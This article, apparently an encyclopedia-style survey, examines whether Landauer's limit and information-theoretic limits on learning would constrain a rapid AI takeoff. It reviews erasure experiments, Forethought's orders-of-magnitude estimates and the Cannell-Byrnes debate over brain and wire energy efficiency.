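# Thermodynamic and information-theoretic limits on AI takeoff

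## Heat, information and takeoff

Physics sets a minimum on the heat that computers give off as they work, and information theory sets a minimum on the data that learning systems need. Research on thermodynamic and information-theoretic limits on AI takeoff is about whether these minimums would hold back AI that had begun to improve very quickly. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is called fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades.

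In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. The amount is tiny, and for decades this limit interested mainly physicists, who used it to settle a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. It matters for AI because it is one of the few limits on computing that better engineering cannot remove, at least for ordinary computers.

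### Erasing a bit

Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a thing is in. If the possible states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. A fair coin flipped and hidden under a cup has one bit of entropy, a hidden coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin in plain view has none. Thermodynamic entropy is the same quantity in different units, joules per kelvin, and grows with the number of microscopic arrangements a system could be in. According to *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026), each bit of uncertainty about what a computer's memory holds adds k ln 2 to the memory's thermodynamic entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The paper assumes that a stored 0 and a stored 1 have equally many microscopic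 arrangements.

*Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (Sagawa, 2013) uses one of the simplest possible memories, a box divided in half by a partition, with a single particle inside. The particle represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. If both are equally likely, the memory's entropy is k ln 2. Resetting the memory to 0, whatever it held before, reduces the two possible states to one and the memory's entropy to zero. By the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2, which is the Landauer limit.

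The same box shows that the limit can be reached in principle. Removing the partition takes no work. A piston then moves in from the right, very slowly, until the particle has only the left half to move in. A gas of one particle in volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes exactly kT ln 2 of work. The particle has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all of that work leaves as heat.

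At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Only operations that discard information must release this heat. John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every elementary step of a computation must release kT ln 2, and Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), credits Landauer with the correction. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be recovered from the output and no minimum heat applies. A NAND gate, from which engineers can build any other logic circuit, takes in two bits and returns one, and three of the four possible inputs give the same output. D'Ambrosia and colleagues state the general rule that the least heat is kT ln 2 for each bit by which the input's entropy exceeds the output's. For a NAND gate with random inputs, the difference is 2 − 0.81,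 or 1.19 bits. Below, a bit erasure means any operation after which the earlier value of a bit can no longer be recovered, whether or not the deletion was intended. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run backwards, would in principle escape the limit.

Landauer's principle has had persistent critics. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett (2011) thought the best objection came from the philosophers John Earman and John Norton. It concerns the puzzle that made the principle famous. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so gets useful work without expending any, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The usual answer is that the demon must keep a record of the molecules and eventually erase it, which takes as much work as the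 sorting gained. Earman and Norton replied that Landauer's principle rests on the second law and so can't be used to defend it. Bennett conceded most of this but held that the principle still explains which step uses up the demon's gain. The objection doesn't affect limits on AI, because anyone trying to bound a chip's efficiency already accepts the second law.

Another objection, which would matter a good deal if it were right, is that a memory can be reset without producing heat. Earman and Norton, and separately Orly Shenker, described devices that seemed to do this. In Earman and Norton's version, a demon follows one of two programs depending on where it finds the particle, and neither program discards information on its own. Bennett replied that both programs end by returning to the same starting instruction, which merges two histories into one and therefore erases information.

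### Two kinds of reversibility

Writers on this subject often confuse two meanings of "reversible". A computation is logically reversible if its input can always be worked out from its output. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it leaves the total entropy of the system and its surroundings unchanged. Erasing a bit with Sagawa's slow piston is logically irreversible, because the old value is lost, but thermodynamically reversible, because the surroundings gain the k ln 2 of entropy that the memory loses. Letting the piston back out slowly recovers kT ln 2 of work, and putting the partition back leaves the memory holding a random bit again, though perhaps a different one.

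Bennett points out that the bits inside a program running on a real computer are seldom random, because the program and its input determine them. A reset circuit treats a 0 and a 1 the same way, so it dissipates kT ln 2 per bit even when there is no uncertainty to remove. Bennett compares this to letting a gas expand into an empty chamber, which yields no work, and then doing work to compress it again. Total entropy does rise in this case, but the loss is avoidable, since a programmer could in principle rearrange the computation so that it never merges two states. The Landauer limit therefore applies to ordinary computing, which discards information as it runs.

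### The first test

For half a century, nobody could measure heat precisely enough to check any of this. Antoine Bérut and colleagues did so in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart, ten thousand times a second, and this acted on the bead like two wells with a barrier between them. The memory read 0 when the bead was in the left well and 1 when it was in the right.

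To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the cell of water sideways so that the drag pushed the bead towards the left well, stopped, and raised the barrier again. A camera tracked the bead 502 times a second, and they calculated the heat from its path and the known force. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

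Slower erasure released less heat on average, and the excess over the limit was inversely proportional to the erasure time. On the fitted curve, a ten-second push released about 1.5 kT, a little more than twice the limit. Extended to an infinitely slow push, the curve gave 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical limit of 0.693 kT. The limit holds only on average. Some individual runs released less heat than that, and a few absorbed heat, because the random jostling of the water occasionally did the work.

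The bead ended in the correct well at most about 95% of the time, so Bérut and colleagues approximated perfect erasure by averaging the heat over the successful runs. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) therefore describes their experiment as a test of partial erasure and reports a more precise test. Later experiments reached the limit in other classical and quantum systems, always by going slowly, according to *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022). There is also evidence that operations that erase no information can dissipate less than the limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved charge across a resistor without erasing information and dissipated far less than kT ln 2. Together, the experiments leave little reason to doubt the limit.

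They also show how much the ideal case differs from a computer. Erasing the bead's bit took seconds and failed about one time in twenty. A transistor switches in roughly 100 picoseconds, about a hundred billion times faster, and a chip with that error rate would be useless for almost anything.

### The price of speed and reliability

*Finite-time Landauer principle* (Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer, 2020) gives bounds on the least work needed to erase a bit in a time τ when the experimenter has complete control over the forces on the particle. In units of kT, this work lies between ln 2 + Var/(2Dτ) and ln 2 + 2Var/(Dτ), where Var is the variance of the particle's initial position and D measures how freely the particle moves through its surroundings. The extra term comes from friction. Drag grows with speed, and work is force times distance, so the loss is proportional to the distance squared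 divided by the time, and halving the time doubles it.

The bounds don't set a single minimum heat for erasing a bit at a given speed, because Var and D depend on the device. A small, mobile particle can allow fast erasure with little heat where a micrometre-sized bead in water cannot. The bounds do show how much heat better control could avoid. Proesmans and colleagues compared three sets of laboratory measurements with their optimum and found that the excess heat was three to six times what it needed to be.

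Reliability requires energy for another reason. A stored bit sits behind an energy barrier, and thermal fluctuations sometimes push it over. *Power dissipation in spintronic devices* gives the chance of this as roughly e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the chance is one half, so the bit can't store information reliably. To reduce errors to one in 10¹⁵, the barrier must be about 35 kT, fifty times the Landauer limit. The simplest way to flip the bit is to make the wanted state lower in energy than the other by the full height of the barrier, and the bit then loses all of that energy as heat.

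Salehi Fashami, Atulasimha and Bandyopadhyay (2012), in *Energy dissipation and error probability in fault-tolerant binary switching*, studied a gentler method in a model of two tiny magnets. Mechanical stress removes the barrier in the second magnet while the field of the first tips it in the right direction. At room temperature this dissipated about 2kT ln(1/p) for an error probability p, which at one error in 10¹⁵ is a hundred times the Landauer limit. By this formula, cutting errors a thousandfold adds only about 14 kT, but their fuller simulations made more errors than it predicts for the same energy. Tolerating errors saves some energy, but *Beyond Thermodynamic Uncertainty Relations* (2021) finds that abrupt switching of very noisy bits still takes at least 2.8 kT for each bit of information that gets through, four times the Landauer limit.

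None of these multiples is a fundamental limit like Landauer's. The barrier has to be high, but no physical law requires its energy to end up as heat. Landauer's own procedure lowers and raises the barrier in a careful sequence and dissipates only kT ln 2, but the bit ends up wrong if the steps happen out of order. Sagawa also points out that the time needed to stay near the limit grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so there is a tradeoff between speed and reliability.

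In an ordinary circuit, a fixed voltage charges a small capacitance, which the circuit then discharges. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, show that charging alone turns as much energy into heat as the capacitance stores, whatever the resistance of the wire. Discharging then loses most of the stored energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) allow 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 for a reliable bit in CMOS, the standard technology of today's chips. That range, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, is a fair working figure for the least energy a fast, dependable, irreversible switch could use. Driving the wires between switches takes additional energy.

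### Remoter limits

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run and how much it can store, regardless of how much heat it gives off. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to pass from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information in a region, proportional to its radius times its energy. Lloyd applied limits of this kind to one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre, with all its mass converted to energy, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Even if each of these counts as ten thousand logical steps, the gap is more than thirty orders of magnitude. Lloyd's computer would also be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. No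 argument in the debate over takeoff depends on these limits.

### Takeoff and its feedback loops

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI that can do AI research would help build better AI, which would do the research better still. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note by Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three such feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. A software-only takeoff would run on the first loop alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips, but a takeoff could also draw on the other two.

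Forethought adds the loops together by means of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better software, so that a doubling of either counts the same. For a given period one can write it as a product:

effective compute = energy used × FLOP per joule × software gain

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP per joule is the number of these operations a chip performs per joule of energy at a stated precision, such as 4-bit or 16-bit. Producing more chips mainly raises the first factor, power, because more chips draw more power. Better chip technology raises the second, FLOP per joule. The Landauer limit caps only this second factor, and only for irreversible chips. Thermodynamics sets no ceiling on the third, algorithmic efficiency. An algorithm that reaches the same result in a tenth of the steps has to release only a tenth of the heat.

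Information theory does limit the third factor, because a system that doesn't know some fact about the world has to get the missing bits from somewhere. Mutual information measures how many bits one variable, such as a model's weights, provides about another, such as the process that produced the data. Better processing can extract more of the bits that the data carry about that process, but it cannot add to them. If AI has to learn something that no existing data contain, a person or machine has to collect new data, and the time this takes may depend little on chip speed.

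Few dispute that these limits exist, but a limit affects a takeoff only if the takeoff reaches it before any other constraint. The speed of light caps the speed of trains, for example, but track, motors and brakes give out first. Whether the heat limit matters depends on how far present chips are from it, and on how much more effective compute a takeoff would need to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If the takeoff needs less improvement than the limit leaves room for, the limit never comes into play. If it needs more, slow experiments or shortages of electricity, chip factories or money may still stop it first. Forethought itself allows that progress could slow long before any physical limit, through diminishing returns or regulation.

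## The view that physical limits are too far away to matter

Many people who expect a fast takeoff accept that the Landauer limit exists but think it doesn't affect their forecasts. They believe chips and algorithms could improve by so many orders of magnitude that AI would transform the world long before it came near a physical limit. Forethought has quantified this claim, and an older argument for it starts from the brain.

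### The inefficient brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superhuman AI, made this argument in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay mainly criticizes forecasting AI by asking when computers will match the brain's computing power. One of its objections is that evolution left the brain far from efficient, so a machine could be as intelligent with much less computing power. The reply *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes the central passage. A neuron signals by letting ions flow across its membrane, and it has to pump thousands of them back across each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. Yudkowsky estimated that the brain therefore uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy for computing as thermodynamics requires at body temperature.

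Biology sometimes does much better. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule cells use as fuel, may be close to 100% efficient. But it is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it, so it has been under strong selection for a very long time. Neurons are much younger, and whatever lets humans reason about science and engineering is younger still. Yudkowsky therefore thought it unlikely that the brain's software was close to optimal either.

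The software half of the argument can be right even if the hardware half is wrong. A person multiplying two four-digit numbers in their head uses far more energy than a pocket calculator, however efficient each neuron is. The brain needs a huge number of signals to do what a purpose-built circuit does in relatively few steps.

The half-million figure compares the energy the brain uses with the minimum its computation would need, so it depends on how much computation each signal is assumed to involve. Critics who assume that each synapse does more computation, and who include the energy needed to send signals along wires, conclude that the brain is close to its limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that part of their case has little to do with thermodynamics. For example, the critics dismiss superconducting wires as impractical, though some superconductors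 already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A thermodynamic proof would apply to every future inventor, including an AI, but a technology that is impractical now may become practical later, especially in a takeoff, when far more inventors would be at work.

A more modest version of the argument doesn't need the half-million figure. *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a person runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence is possible on the power of a large light bulb. Humans also learn from much less data than AI does. This doesn't show that a machine could be more efficient than the brain, but a takeoff might not require that. A machine as capable as a person that used ten times as much power would draw one kilowatt. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would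 cost about $900 a year, a small fraction of a researcher's salary.

### Forethought's estimate

Forethought published its estimate in March 2025 to accompany *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill. The estimate covers how much each of the three feedback loops (software, chip technology and chip production) could add to effective compute before reaching a physical limit. It excludes regulation and other human obstacles.

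Forethought's software estimate compares the computation needed to train an AI with the computation a person uses to learn. It puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for thirty years. It assumes that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. OpenAI had used about ten thousand times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, and Forethought assumes the same increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6. If a FLOP in GPT-6 were about as useful as one in a brain, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, so software could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient.

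Human learning is probably not the best possible, so the estimate adds another four to ten orders of magnitude from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden. Some of this gain would come from better data, since people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and the brain sees very little data for its size. The rest would come from better algorithms, since the brain has to satisfy biological constraints, people can share what they know only through language, and evolution is a blind search. Some people also learn much better than others, which suggests that the typical brain is not at the limit of what is possible. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

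Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within today's technology and about six in all. The larger figure comes from the Landauer limit, which permits about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers returns one 8-bit number, so it loses about eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule at 8-bit precision. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, without stating a precision, so the gap is about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computers could exceed this limit.

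Ten erasures is a very low count. An ordinary circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers has hundreds of gates, and most of them discard information. To lose only ten bits, a circuit would have to keep or undo nearly all its intermediate results, which would make it largely reversible. Ho and colleagues also allow 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit for a reliable bit, which alone reduces the possible improvement by one or two orders of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude is therefore optimistic for chips that work anything like today's. Leading AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to If Anyone Builds It, and at that rate an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take more than forty years, though a takeoff might go much faster.

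Energy sets the limit on chip production. By Forethought's figures, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000 times. Together these give a factor of 300,000, which the estimate counts as five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine, for a total of 14. This is the firmest of the three estimates. The sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³, so the true ratio is, if anything, somewhat higher than estimated. These figures don't measure how quickly anyone could build the panels.

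Because effective compute is a product, orders of magnitude from different loops add up:

| What drives the takeoff | Sum | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 12 + 6 | 18 |
| All three loops, with energy captured on Earth | 12 + 6 + 5 | 23 |
| All three loops, with all the sun's output | 12 + 6 + 14 | 32 |

These numbers are enormous compared with past progress. GPT-4 came out four years after GPT-2 and used about ten thousand times as much computing power. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over four years, that multiplies effective compute by another 64, so GPT-4 had nearly six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent page, and GPT-4 could pass professional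 exams. Twelve more orders of magnitude, with no additional chips, would be about two more jumps of that size.

### How much computing GPT-6 took

The guess of 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 was much too high. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its training run, the company's largest so far, used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days and would take more than thirty years to reach 10²⁹.

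This calculation is rough, but other evidence also puts a run of 10²⁹ FLOP well out of reach for now. The largest training run that Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to handle more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁹ would occupy the whole site for nearly two years.

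The guess was wrong because it assumed that training compute would keep rising about a hundredfold with each whole-number step in a model's name. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains. OpenAI could have scaled up the later stages of training, but this would have taken more time, and the company was probably under pressure to release the model.

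Anthropic seems to have needed even less compute. In December 2026 its chief science officer published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). At about the same time, his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov noted that because McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more, and considered 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0.

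Astra is at least a fair stand-in for the capable model assumed in the estimate. It scored 98% on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If training it took about 10²⁷ FLOP, it used three orders of magnitude more compute than a human lifetime of learning, instead of five. The midpoint for software then falls from 12 to 10, and the other sums fall to 16, 21 and 30. If training took 10²⁶ FLOP, the midpoint for software would be 9.

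Past software progress may account for some of the missing room. If better algorithms let OpenAI train a model of this quality with a hundredth of the computing that people expected, that gain won't be available in a future takeoff. But a correction of two or three orders of magnitude barely weakens the argument when so many remain.

### The brain as a yardstick

The comparison with human learning is harder to correct, because nobody knows how many FLOP a brain's activity is equivalent to. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Forethought assumed, software has one order of magnitude less room to improve, and an equal error in the other direction would add one.

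A frontier model has also read far more than any person could, so part of its extra computation went into learning things that no single human knows. The real gap in efficiency is therefore smaller than the raw difference in computation. Comparing a single training run with a human lifetime also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain and the experiments that researchers did before the run, and it is hard to say which omission matters more.

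The four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson said he had asked various people how algorithms might improve on the brain and to guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the results. He included "fundamental improvements" after a reviewer suggested them, to avoid erring on the low side. He accepted that the uncertainty was much wider than the range in the paper's simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic takeoffs more likely. Forethought calls its own estimate a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

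Taken literally, the estimate implies that perfect software could train a model as capable as GPT-6 on one Nvidia H100 in less than two minutes. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10²⁹ is 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the chip could perform in that time running at full speed on 16-bit numbers. Training would take a little over a day at the cautious end of the range and a tenth of a second at the other end. A tenth of a second is hard to believe, since even an ideal learner has to take in enough data to learn from. Perhaps the largest gains would be available only to much bigger training runs, but nothing in the estimate shows this.

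The cautious end of the range is therefore the better test of the view. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ FLOP and software can beat the brain by only four orders of magnitude, software still has six orders of magnitude of improvement left, about the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That could still take AI far past human level. For software alone, the argument fails only if human learning is already close to the best possible, or if the brain does far more computing than people usually suppose. Even then, the other two loops would remain.

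### A lower ceiling for software alone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less confident that software could get so far without more chips. In its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI eventually levels off at "the limits of intelligence", but some simulated takeoffs stall before even reaching superintelligence and need more computing power to continue. The group defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the stalled runs, the effective ceiling for software on a fixed stock of chips is below that level.

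The difference comes partly from what each group measures. Davidson and Houlden look mainly at how quickly better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project looks at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI with better taste learns more from each experiment, but it still needs chips to run them, and good ideas become harder to find. If that difficulty grows faster than taste improves, progress slows, no matter how much better the software could be in principle.

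The two groups could both be right, because the 12 orders of magnitude describe how much software could improve, while the simulations concern how much of that improvement researchers would find with the chips they have. If a takeoff stalled in this way, the cause would be a shortage of experiments, and software would still be far from its physical limit.

The AI Futures Project doesn't treat such a stall as final. With Eli Lifland's settings, its model gives a 43% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised his own estimate to 60%, largely because the model leaves out how AI could help design and build more hardware.

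## The view that the brain is near the limit, so takeoff must be slow

Jacob Cannell, who runs a GPU rental marketplace, thinks the brain is already about as efficient as a conventional computer can be. If he is right, machines that match the brain will have little room left to improve, which limits how fast a takeoff could be. *Brain Efficiency* sets out the physics, using the chips of 2021 as its standard. In 2023 he used that analysis in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* to attack Yudkowsky's half-million figure. The essay caused so much argument that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money for careful technical reviews, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Several people with backgrounds in physics and electronics then checked the calculations.

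Cannell's claim covers only conventional, irreversible hardware, which in his view includes the brain. He accepts that reversible computers could one day use less energy than the brain, but doubts they will be practical soon enough to matter for the arrival of human-level AI.

### From reliable bits to a slow takeoff

Cannell begins with the energy needed for a reliable bit, in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. By his figures, a bit of 0.02 electronvolts, barely above the Landauer limit, is wrong 49% of the time, a bit of 0.1 electronvolts is wrong about 1% of the time, and errors almost disappear at 1 electronvolt. He therefore uses 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable bit and 1 electronvolt for a reliable one.

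Cannell then applies this energy per erasure to wires, which fill most of the volume of both brains and chips. He treats a wire as a row of devices, each about a nanometre long, that copy a bit from one to the next. Each copy erases the device's previous bit, so sending a bit uses the full energy again at every nanometre. He chose a nanometre because it is roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt, which limits how tightly electronic devices can be packed. This gives about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre for fairly reliable signals, and about 10 for weak signals with heavy error correction. Wires on real chips lose about that much energy, and he regards the match as strong evidence for his model.

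The brain contains roughly a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, the fibres that carry signals out of and into neurons. If they carry 10 bits a second on average, Cannell's estimate of the energy needed to send a bit a given distance implies that the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals are less reliable.

The remaining energy goes to the synapses, where one neuron passes a signal to another. Cannell thinks a synapse does roughly what an artificial neural network does when it multiplies an input by a weight. It does this in analog form, so the size of the signal depends on how many charged particles cross a membrane. A count of N particles varies randomly by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's own formula gives about 100,000, close to the number of ions neuroscientists estimate for a typical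 synaptic signal. If each particle takes about 0.1 electronvolts, the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations he thinks the brain performs each second need another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, though 20 is the more common figure. With either figure, his estimate of the minimum power needed for wires and synapses together is within about a factor of ten of what the brain uses. He calls the brain efficient for its size, but allows that a more compact one could use less power because it would need less wire.

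Cannell thinks today's chips are less efficient than brains. A 2021 GPU, using roughly 300 watts, could perform about as many operations a second as the brain, but it had to fetch the weights from separate memory chips. By his figures, moving 10¹⁴ 8-bit numbers a second across one centimetre of wire takes about a kilowatt, a hundred times the brain's power. The brain avoids this by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it. Cannell expects chips to close the gap only by copying this layout, an approach called neuromorphic computing.

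Takeoff depends on how much room for improvement is left after machines match the brain. Cannell reasons that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips could keep improving for about two decades past that point, and an intelligence explosion could compress those decades into a much shorter time. If the brain is near the limit, chips that match it have little room left to improve. He expects limited room in software as well, since the same evolution that refined the neurons also refined how they learn, but he calls this part of the case "softer and less quantitative".

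### The price of a reliable bit

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a reliable bit has to store 1 electronvolt of energy, but that erasing the bit doesn't have to waste all of it. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, an engineer who works on reversible computing. Frank assumes in one section that erasing a bit loses all its energy, but explains in the next that a machine can recover part of it. Cannell answered that conventional chips recover none of it, and that erasure at the bare Landauer limit takes almost unlimited time or fails half the time.

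DaemonicSigil calculated in a follow-up, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, that around kT of energy is enough to erase a bit very reliably. Cannell objected that the calculation averaged over many bits, whereas a logic circuit needs a particular bit to be right at a particular moment.

DaemonicSigil has the better case as far as the laws of physics go. Landauer's own procedure loses only kT ln 2, no matter how high the barrier protecting the bit is. A device can also produce little heat without being very slow. Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues stored a bit in a single magnetic molecule that settles very quickly, and according to TU Delft's *Challenging the physical limits of a computation*, they sped up a simple operation while staying close to the Landauer limit.

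But ordinary chips don't work like this. The clock signals that drive a chip look the same forwards and backwards in time, and a device driven this way must give off more heat to make fewer errors, even if it runs slowly. Cannell's range of 0.1 to 1 electronvolt, or roughly 6 to 56 times the Landauer limit, also overlaps with the 10 to 100 times that Ho and colleagues allow for today's chip technology. His estimate of the energy per bit is sensible for conventional chips, but thermodynamics doesn't require that much. Cannell agreed that he should write "limits for conventional computation".

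### Wires

The part about wires held up less well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, rejected it in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Byrnes, 2023). Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. Byrnes points out that all the data on Earth travels around the sun every year with almost no energy used.

If each nanometre of wire held its own bit, overwriting those bits with each new signal would use energy. Byrnes considers a wire 100 micrometres long, which Cannell would divide into about 100,000 pieces. The voltage at one end takes around a tenth of a nanosecond to change, and the signal crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time. The voltage therefore rises and falls along the whole wire together, so the wire holds only one bit at a time and no piece overwrites its neighbour.

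Real wires do lose energy, for a different reason. A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, and the energy lost in charging it grows with the square of the voltage. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because at lower voltages too many electrons leak over its barrier, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts for its signal to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both, because it would be extremely difficult to convert between the two voltages billions of times over. Byrnes concludes that the wires lose about a million times more energy than necessary. He mentions possible remedies, such as microscopic voltage converters and switches that work at lower voltages, but isn't confident that any will reach commercial chips.

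Byrnes's account also explains why Cannell's figures match real chips. Charging a typical chip wire to 500 millivolts half the time loses about 11 femtojoules per millimetre, which is near the bottom of Cannell's range. Both models fit the measurements, so the match can't show that Cannell's is right.

A physical cable gives a better test. Ege Erdil proposed this test in the prize thread, and a nanoelectronics physicist who posts as spxtr did the calculation for a 100-metre coaxial cable. If one watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and the other 906 turn into heat. Given the thermal noise in the cable, the signal that arrives could carry about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the lost power by the bit rate and the cable's length gives about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, two hundred times less than Cannell's lower figure.

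A weaker signal does even better. DaemonicSigil showed that if a line itself loses nothing, the energy needed to send one bit through thermal noise is

energy per bit = kT × x / log₂(1 + x)

where x is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The energy falls as x gets smaller and approaches kT ln 2, the same as the Landauer limit, for the entire length of the line. Erdil applied the same idea to spxtr's cable, including its losses, and found a minimum of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ joules per bit per millimetre. That is some thirty billion times below Cannell's figure, though a cable could only approach it by sending information extremely slowly.

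Cannell replied that the equipment people actually use with coaxial cables takes 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. spxtr pointed out that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. Cannell's better reply was that coaxial cables are far too thick for a chip and need bulky devices to send and receive the signal. He later regretted calling his wire figure "fundamental" and said he had meant a tradeoff between size, speed and energy. He still thinks it significant that evolution and human engineers, working with very different materials, arrived at similar energies for moving a bit.

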